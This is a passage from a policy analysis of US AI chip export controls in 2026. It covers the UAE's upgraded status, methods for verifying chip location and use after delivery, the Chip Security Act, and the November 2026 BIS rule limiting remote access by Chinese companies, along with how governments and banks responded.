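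The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He called the rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the rule advanced decades of US-UAE cooperation. In response to the security criticism, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate", and the company said the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

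The payment and its timing are good reasons for Congress to investigate, but they do not show that anyone traded chips for money. The war, the defense partnership and years of Emirati lobbying could explain the UAE's new status without such a trade. But Kessler's denial covers only his own conversations, and BIS gave no specific reason for promising favorable review to MGX, a single company connected to the same sheikh.

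The new system also gives officials fewer chances to object. When G42 needed a license for each purchase, agencies could argue over its Chinese customers every time. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the administration would no longer have room for that debate. The debate could reopen for G42 and Core42 in April 2027, when their approvals expire, but the approvals for Emirati government agencies do not expire.

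## Checking chips after delivery

Now that US officials no longer review each of G42's purchases, they depend more on checking the chips after delivery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. A buyer under an AI agreement would claim that it still has the chips, which is fairly easy to check. It would also claim that the chips are at the approved site, that only approved customers use them, and that nobody is training a forbidden model on them. The last of these is very hard to check.

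Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
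| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer screening | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer screening | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
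| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means that even a buyer with a government's resources would find the method hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods. None of the ten methods can show what model someone trained.

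### Counting serial numbers

To take an inventory, an inspector compares the serial numbers in the racks with a list of the chips the seller delivered. If the labels are genuine, a match proves that those chips were there that day. It does not show whether there are other chips that are not on the list, or what work the chips were doing.

The method is old, but the records it needs are incomplete. BIS has license applications and export filings, which show what exporters shipped over time but not what a site holds now. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The data center approval program did require them, but BIS ended that program in November 2026.

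An inspector with a good list doesn't have to check every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a buyer has received 35,000 GB300s, the number BIS approved for G42 in 2025, and 350 of them (1%) are gone. A check of 300 chips finds at least one missing with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The same check is much weaker against smaller losses. The last column below applies the assumptions of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to the missing chips, supposing that someone runs them as one cluster:

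| Chips missing | Chance that a check of 300 finds one | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 (5%) | Over 99.9% | 2 days |
| 350 (1%) | 95% | 10 days |
| 175 (0.5%) | 78% | 20 days |
| 35 (0.1%) | 26% | 14 weeks |

Even 35 missing chips could be enough to break the draft's training limit in a little over three months. An inspector would have to check nearly 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that they were gone. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because the formula behind that figure doesn't apply if the operator knows beforehand which racks the inspector will open.

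A missing chip may have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year, so the loss of 35 could be hidden among the replacements. Members would need something like the draft treaty's strict rule for broken chips.

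### Inspecting the site

An inspector who visits can check whether the servers are real and running. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarize it, alleges that inspectors were meant to see non-working replicas with copied labels after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check them on arrival and confirm that the equipment works. Attestation is a stronger test because a powered-on chip must prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, which a replica with a copied label couldn't do.

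It also matters whether audits are announced in advance. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a law requiring only "periodic" audits would let an operator move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

Auditors can avoid some travel by using fixed cameras or by directing the site's staff through a live video tour. During the tour, they can ask to see a particular rack or have someone hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a prerecorded or AI-generated video as live. Instead of visiting, they can also pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so removing a few for inspection should cause little disruption. BIS would first need a register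 of owners and trained staff at US embassies and consulates. An AI agreement that included China would probably need drop-off points that both the US and China trusted.

These methods all check sites the inspector already knows about. International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the 1980s partly because they focused on particular facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* finds a similar gap for chips. It reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, located the facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so governments could find more. But satellites reliably detect only data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 350 missing GB300s in the example are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s and could fit in an ordinary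 building.

### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS would struggle to visit many data centers. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The budget must also cover controls on many goods besides AI chips. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would not fully close the gap even if Congress provided it. The US Senate had earlier found that the agency lacked resources and relied on chipmakers to comply voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

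Avellar and Grunewald don't say how many inspectors BIS has or how many data center visits it makes, so their account raises a general concern about capacity but can't be used to estimate how many sites BIS could cover. The agency has an export control officer in the UAE, but regularly inspecting a 5-gigawatt campus would be a large job for one office.

Avellar and Grunewald would shift much of the work to private auditors. BIS has no system for accrediting them, so it would have to create one first. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. Nvidia knows its products better than any government does, but it would lose business if it reported a customer.

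### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location by answering a signal from a landmark server, a computer at a known place that the inspector trusts. The chip signs its answer with its built-in key, so the server knows which chip replied. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

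A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within 1,000 km. The chip is normally closer, because cables follow indirect routes and equipment takes time to respond. As Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials can use the delay to rule out greater distances. A slow reply rules out very little, because a busy network can delay the reply from a chip in the next building.

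A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server that contacted it. Whether that is close enough depends on which countries are nearby. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the reply rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. If the server is in Abu Dhabi, the chip could still be in much of southern Iran, so an inspector would want a reply within about 2 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 200 km. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

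The method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect diversion from a ship or warehouse. A skilled operator may also be able to distort the delay, and an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify the result. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge these weaknesses, which make their "high" rating look generous when a state backs the buyer. More landmarks and a register of approved sites would help.

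Location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than 3% of the budget requested for BIS. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research center, found that signals were the cheapest option under the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

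The technology was partly ready by the end of 2026. Developers had demonstrated a simple version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia was promoting its own free tool, Fleet Intelligence, to customers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as a program on the customer's servers that sends readings to a cloud service Nvidia runs. It works with three generations of chips but uses attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it gives weaker proof of identity for the older H100 and H200.

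On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool at neoclouds outside the United States (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how it would verify locations during audits.

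### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

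The committee's version of the bill, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Location signals or on-site audits would qualify, and a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also listed certifications by American companies that kept control of the chips. Commerce could waive some requirements that would harm US competitiveness. Exporters would therefore need some way to detect diversion, but not every chip would necessarily have to report its location.

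According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. But they may know less than the operator, because they often sell through server makers and resellers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia has since required its Fleet Intelligence tool abroad, which makes it harder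 to argue that tracking is infeasible, though the tool may not meet whatever standard Commerce sets.

### Customer and usage records

An auditor can't tell from a chip's location who is using it over a network. To find out, the auditor needs the data center's customer files, including owners, executives and intended uses, and can compare them with US blacklists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest software that searches company filings for hidden connections. This is ready to use, but it works best before a sale or rental begins. It can miss a well-made front company, and an accurate file may be out of date within months.

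Usage records show how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies calculate it from billing and allocation logs:

operations used = top speed per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at half their top 8-bit speed uses about 7.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly eight times the draft treaty's training limit. That total alone wouldn't prove a violation, because the customer may have spent the whole period answering questions with an existing model. The same use of 100 chips would total 7.7 × 10^23 operations, so a customer could not have exceeded the limit on those chips alone.

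A customer could also spread a project across several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. BIS has no such system for computing, but its November 2026 limits on remote access give it more reason to want one.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) puts several of these checks into one scheme for a site. G42 says that it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments, and that advanced American chips will operate inside it. The company describes:

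- controls on who can enter the site and log in to its systems;
- screening and authorization of staff;
- continuous monitoring and logging;
- separation of the regulated systems from others.

G42 says the controls are "aligned with" American cybersecurity standards, including the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. This is a weaker assurance than a certificate from an auditor who has tested the site.

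In February 2026 G42 also announced plans for a "common operating picture", according to The National (2026). The system would continuously show the location, control and authorized use of American chips, and would use cryptography to track computing work. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says G42 is piloting the system and that it gives American partners a real-time view. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system but called it voluntary. If no license or contract requires it, G42 could presumably stop using it.

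There is much less outside evidence that the scheme works. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, G42 says the RTE was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The department has still not published its security standard. Neither G42's announcement nor the UAE ambassador's promise of audits in 2025 names an auditor. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads*, a trade commentary, calls the controls "company-described commitments" and says no independent results are public on how well access controls work or whether the logs are complete. It suggests asking who can alter the tracking records and which exceptions an auditor can see.

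These gaps don't show that G42's security is poor. US officials may have inspected the site and kept their findings secret. But another supplier in an AI agreement could not rely on findings it had never seen.

### Finding out what someone trained

A location check gives the same result whether a chip is running a hospital's scheduling software or training a forbidden model. It can help enforce a ban on resale, which is a security term, but not a limit on training. For safeguard terms, inspectors also need evidence of what the chips are computing.

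*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking for large training runs. It argues that a rule banning dangerous AI directly would be ideal, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to write one. Inspectors would first exclude computers that could not support a large training run, then look closely at the rest. On the draft treaty's assumptions, a university with eight H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so inspectors could largely leave it alone, but a national data center would need constant attention.

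For those larger sites, *How to Catch a GPU* proposes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and devices that measure each cluster's power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun some of the operator's declared work. For a training run, the operator would keep the code, the data, and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the run and check whether they got the same model.

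A match supports the operator's account of that job, but the operator may also have run another job that it never declared. Inspectors therefore have to account for all of the site's computing time. If the declared work explains only 60% of it, they need to find out what the chips were doing for the other 40%. Power readings can show that chips were busy at times logged as idle.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals, which rely more on people than on these technical checks. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and only three include rerunning declared work. This fits what is available in 2026, since inspectors and logs can already be used but proof of training is still being researched.

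*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that its full set of measures will be sufficient, partly because inspectors who remain unsure could have the chips powered off or the whole site shut down. That power makes sense among members that have agreed to it, but a seller would have it over a data center in an outside state only if the buyer accepted it in the terms of sale. The buyer would also have to declare its training runs in advance, keep the records and let inspectors stay, none of which US export rules generally require.

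### Sovereignty and trade secrets

Buyers may see even a simple location check as foreign surveillance, since a government that built a data center to depend less on others might have to let its servers report to an American company. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could create security weaknesses in the chips and endanger allied countries that use them. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would help Chinese competitors. Some buyers probably share the concern.

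Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that the checks can be quite limited. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, a site that keeps its chips off the internet could choose audits, and companies rather than the government would prove where the chips are. The group's *The Chip Security Act* also says that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring kill switches, which would not stop a manufacturer from adding one. A worried buyer would want the seller to rule them out in the contract.

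Checks on training are harder to defend because they reveal more about the customer's work. In Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an industry group objected when a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". It warned that foreign customers would worry more about privacy and security if companies had to tell the US government what tasks American chips were running. Those fears are reasonable, since the inspecting country may be home to a developer's main competitors.

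Cryptographic proof of training is meant to solve this problem by letting an inspector confirm what ran without seeing the code or data. Until it works reliably, members could have inspectors rerun jobs on computers inside the buyer's data center and take away only the result. They could also recruit inspectors from countries with no frontier developers. An inspector would still learn something about the model. A buyer that found this unacceptable could rent supervised computing power in a member state, but inspectors there would want to see the same work.

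## Narrowing or withdrawing access

If an inspector finds a forbidden training run, or the buyer won't let the inspector in, the seller has to respond while the chips are running in another country. It can't easily take them back, and no US rule requires chips to have a remote off switch. Most of the seller's other options involve withholding something the buyer will want later.

### What a supplier can do after delivery

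| Measure | Effect on chips already delivered |
|---|---|
| Stop new sales | None |
| Stop spare parts and repairs | Slow, as chips fail and the buyer can't replace them |
| Stop software updates | Slow; old software keeps working, but security flaws remain and newer models may run badly |
| Require a license for a changed use | Immediate in law, if the operator obeys |
| Blacklist the company | Indirect, through suppliers, banks and customers that stop dealing with it |
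| Restrict imports from the state | None on the chips, but the state loses export earnings |

Stopping sales and spare parts hardly affects a site that already has all the chips it needs. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% a year, a site that started with 35,000 chips and got no new ones would still have about 34,200 after five years. Better algorithms might even let it train a more capable model in the fifth year than in the first.

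Narrowing or withdrawing access puts more pressure on a buyer that plans to grow. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030, would lose far more from a halt in sales than a state that wanted only one national data center. Members of an AI agreement could keep some of this leverage by delivering chips in stages and inspecting each batch before sending the next.

Blacklisting a company can affect the chips it already has if the host government cooperates. A company that loses its building and power supply can't use its chips, whoever owns them. The United States blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies in November 2026 over suspected smuggling. Malaysia then promised to tell its data center operators not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

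### The license requirement for five countries

The most detailed recent example of narrowing access is the rule on remote access that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used a 2018 law to skip prior notice and public comment. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

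Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says the four Asian countries were hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese AI companies. He cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. He finds Brazil's inclusion harder to explain, but notes that the country has a lot of computing power and looser rules on disclosing who runs a business.

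The five governments lost license-free access partly because of a scandal at Nvidia, an American company, which also influenced the timing. Jensen Huang had briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Fedasiuk thinks the affair made several US agencies more willing to act.

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, considering US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far the country helps BIS with enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). This policy is stricter than the one for many countries that already needed licenses. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists a presumption of approval for the UAE and for countries in groups D:1 and D:4. Those groups include Saudi Arabia, so on paper a Saudi buyer can now get a license more easily than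 a Singaporean one.

Buyers with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent company, need no license under the five-country requirement. In return, the exporter must report every month on:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any other users;
- the product, its TPP and the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

These reports give BIS a running count of deliveries to American companies' sites but don't cover how the chips are used after they arrive. The exemption may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the president has recently talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad.

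The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't specify how much diversion would get a country added, so a government can't tell how close it is.

### The limit on remote access

A second requirement applies in every country outside the United States. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 state. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

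BIS didn't say how many chips that is, but the National Law Review worked it out. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th chip therefore crosses the threshold. The shares below compare this with a site of 35,000 chips, the size of G42's 2025 approval:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Share of a 35,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.2% |
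| Nvidia B300, used in the GB300 | 54,000 | 223 | 0.64% |

GB300s usually come in racks of 72, so the fourth rack crosses the threshold. A site with 35,000 of them would have about 486 racks. Its operator could rent three of them to Chinese companies without triggering the requirement.

A threshold this low would stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier-scale cluster at one site. But under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's training limit, in about 15 days. A customer just below the threshold could reach that limit almost as quickly. The threshold also doesn't apply to Malaysian, French or American customers, who could rent the whole site and use it for any training run.

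BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two large sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the seller needs a license.

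It is less clear whether small customers' shares are counted together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to what one company receives, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. A cautious operator would add up what all its Chinese customers receive.

According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also covers indirect access, where a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An operator in Thailand would therefore have to ask a Japanese customer both who owns it and who will receive its models.

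Sellers must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 state directly or indirectly controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption gives data centers a strong incentive to disclose, because BIS can hold up a sale without proving that anyone misused a chip. It also creates a problem for operators whose local privacy laws forbid them to name customers.

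BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the seller files details with the agency. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. The exemption is uncertain because, as Katten points out, the introduction to the rule says operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days.

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because the chips in them are not exported. Under it, a Chinese company could apparently still rent 10,000 H100s in Texas. Members of an AI agreement would need limits that also applied at home, or outside states would reasonably ask why the same computing was dangerous only on their territory.

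### Chips already in place

The rule applies to installed chips when their use changes. If a data center begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold after delivery, BIS treats this as a new transfer, and the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a license. This applies even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase. Exporters who ship without a license must warn recipients about the requirement.

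An AI agreement could impose safeguards the same way, through a legal duty that stays with the chip. The duty would bind later owners as well, whereas a sales contract binds only the buyer who signed it. Members could make the trigger a training run above the agreed limit, where BIS uses the customer's nationality. The duty would still work only if someone found out about the run and the operator had something to lose.

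BIS gave data centers already serving Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The period applies only to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. A&O Shearman notes that the rule does not define this term here, though it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify.

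The US has limited power over chips once they are installed. An operator with no American business might ignore a fine, so BIS threatens to restrict its future chip purchases instead. But an operator that already has all the chips it wants, and a Chinese customer willing to pay well, might accept those restrictions in order to serve that customer.

### The dispute over earlier rules

In the November rule, BIS also reinterprets an older one. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 state. BIS now says that this wording always covered chips in other people's data centers if a Chinese company buys them, directly or indirectly, or if it is the only remote user or takes more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves.

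Lawyers doubt the law was so clear. The National Law Review objects that BIS has made the ban retroactive, since the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, cites a 2009 BIS advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. Wiley concludes that nothing barred data centers from offering remote access before November 2026. Fedasiuk adds that the Commerce Department's own lawyers once decided it lacked the authority to control such services.

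BIS can partly answer the critics. The old opinions were about renting out computing power, whereas the 2023 rule was about shipping chips, which is plainly an export. A server that a Chinese company pays for and uses alone is arguably "for" that company wherever it is located. But the critics have the better case on fair warning, because if BIS had meant this in 2023, it could have said so before companies spent three years building data centers for Chinese customers.

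The old rule can also restrict deals that the new one allows. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s is far below the 12 million threshold. But if those 400 chips make up the whole data center, the company is its only user, and under BIS's reading of the old rule, the seller needed a license to ship them.

A supplier could reinterpret the terms after an outside state has complied with them. Members of an AI agreement could reduce this risk by letting the certifier issue binding interpretations. A buyer that followed an interpretation would keep its access until the certifier changed that interpretation and gave notice.

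### Responses from Malaysia, Singapore and industry

Malaysia promised to comply but said it lacked the information to do so. On November 18, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the AI chip restrictions and said the government was looking into alleged re-exports. Malaysia would notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for companies.

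On December 1, Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His officials wanted to record the buyers and watch for later shipments abroad. BIS will hold much of this information, because exporters must now send it either license applications or monthly reports. Customs officers can't track chips they don't know about, so if an AI agreement judged a state by its export controls, its members would have to share such records with that state.

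Malaysia also had a lot at stake. Data center and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions could cut 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of current construction. Ministers played down the risk. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Western companies owned most of the large data centers and used them mainly for their own needs, and Johari told operators to go ahead with their projects.

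Singapore was less receptive. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government does not enforce US export controls but doesn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the Russian news site The Insider. He promised tough action against companies that break Singapore's own laws. A supplier that wanted Singapore to match its export controls would have to persuade it to change those laws.

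Banks responded quickly. The same report says Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks began asking clients about who used their chips and whether they complied with the rule. American banks added new conditions to pending deals. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A data center that depends on loans may lose its funding well before BIS decides whether it did anything wrong.

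Law firms told operators to rewrite their contracts. Katten recommends clauses that forbid resale and use by companies from restricted countries, and that let operators audit customers and suspend or end their service. An operator could then cut off a customer within hours, much faster than a government could act from abroad. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines for export violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, which gives companies more reason to be careful. Fedasiuk calls the rule a major step forward but says everything will depend on enforcement.

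### The Korean-owned chip factories in China

BIS gave the buyers more time when it withdrew access in 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make memory chips in China at factories that need American equipment. BIS had approved these factories as validated end users. In late August 2025, it announced that it would revoke this status on December 31, 120 days after the official notice.

BIS called the arrangement a loophole that gave foreign companies an advantage over American ones, but it didn't accuse the factories of breaking their terms. It said it intended to license what the factories needed for existing production, but not for expansion or better technology. Reuters reported in late December, citing unnamed people, that the United States had approved equipment shipments to both companies for 2026. The approvals were annual, so the companies would have to apply again the next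 year.

| | Korean-owned factories | Buyers in the five countries | Data centers already serving Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 120 days | 3 days, with 30 days to complete shipments under way | 90 days |
| Reason | A policy change | Risk of diversion in the country | Remote access by Chinese companies |
| How access continues | Annual approval | License, or American ownership | License, or less computing power for those customers |

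Annual approval gives the supplier regular leverage without requiring it to find the buyer at fault, much as the ozone treaty's exemptions lapsed unless the Parties renewed them. It works especially well on a factory, which constantly needs parts and service for its machines. Members who copied this approach would have to tie approval to something a data center needs every year, such as new chips or permission to run large training jobs.

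Yearly renewal also makes long investments risky. A factory or data center can take years to pay for itself, and its owner can't easily borrow against access that might end within a year. Members could offer longer approvals to buyers with a good record while keeping the right to suspend those approvals for a breach.

### Notice, penalties and a way back

Members of an AI agreement would need different notice periods for policy changes and violations. When members tighten a rule, a buyer that has kept its promises should get months to adjust. A buyer that has started a forbidden training run should get no notice, because on the draft treaty's assumptions, a site with 35,000 GB300s could perform about 900 times as much computation as the draft's training limit allows in a 90-day grace period. Members could suspend the disputed work at once and let the buyer contest the finding while its other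 services kept running.

Long notice also gives buyers time to stockpile. If a buyer knows sales will end in four months, it can order as many chips as possible before then, so members would have to cap orders from the day they gave notice.

Penalties should match the severity of the breach. If members ended all sales over a late inventory report, the buyer would have nothing more to lose by starting a forbidden training run. Members could pause deliveries until the report arrived, suspend the site if it refused an inspection, and blacklist the company and its owners for a forbidden run. They would act against the whole state only as a last resort, if its government protected the violator.

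BIS has published a range of penalties for states that tolerate evasion of the November rule:

- restrictions on imports from the state;
- new license requirements for chips;
- a lower status in the US export control system;
- blacklisting of the people and companies involved, or temporary bans on exports to them.

But BIS didn't say what a state must do to incur each one, or whether it would start with the mildest. It also didn't define tolerating evasion, so Malaysia, which says it doesn't know who imports the chips, can't be sure whether ignorance counts. Import restrictions would hurt Malaysia badly, because record exports driven by demand for AI-related products helped its economy grow by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Such restrictions would be a much weaker threat to a state that sells little to the United States.

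The rule gives the five governments no formal appeal. They can negotiate, and anyone can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, but the requirements apply in the meantime. A blacklisted company can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it. Under US regulations, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if the others would remove it. An AI agreement would need an easier way off its own list, such as a review, by a set deadline, by people who took no part in the original decision.

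Countries that lose access also need published criteria for regaining it. The Financial Action Task Force agrees action plans with grey-listed countries, but BIS gave the five countries nothing similar. Malaysia could register every chip, prosecute smugglers and admit American inspectors, and still not know whether BIS would lift the license requirement. Those steps could help individual license applications, since reviewers consider a country's controls and cooperation, but reviewers would still decide each application separately.

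BIS also did not offer an exemption to data centers with good safeguards. The November rule abolished the approval program for data centers, though the older program, used mainly for chipmakers, remains. Apart from the UAE's list of approved buyers, the main exemption depends on American ownership. A Malaysian operator with resident inspectors and a cap on training would need a license for its next shipment, but an American-owned competitor in Malaysia with neither safeguard would not need one if its supplier filed monthly reports.

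## Whether access removes the reason to join

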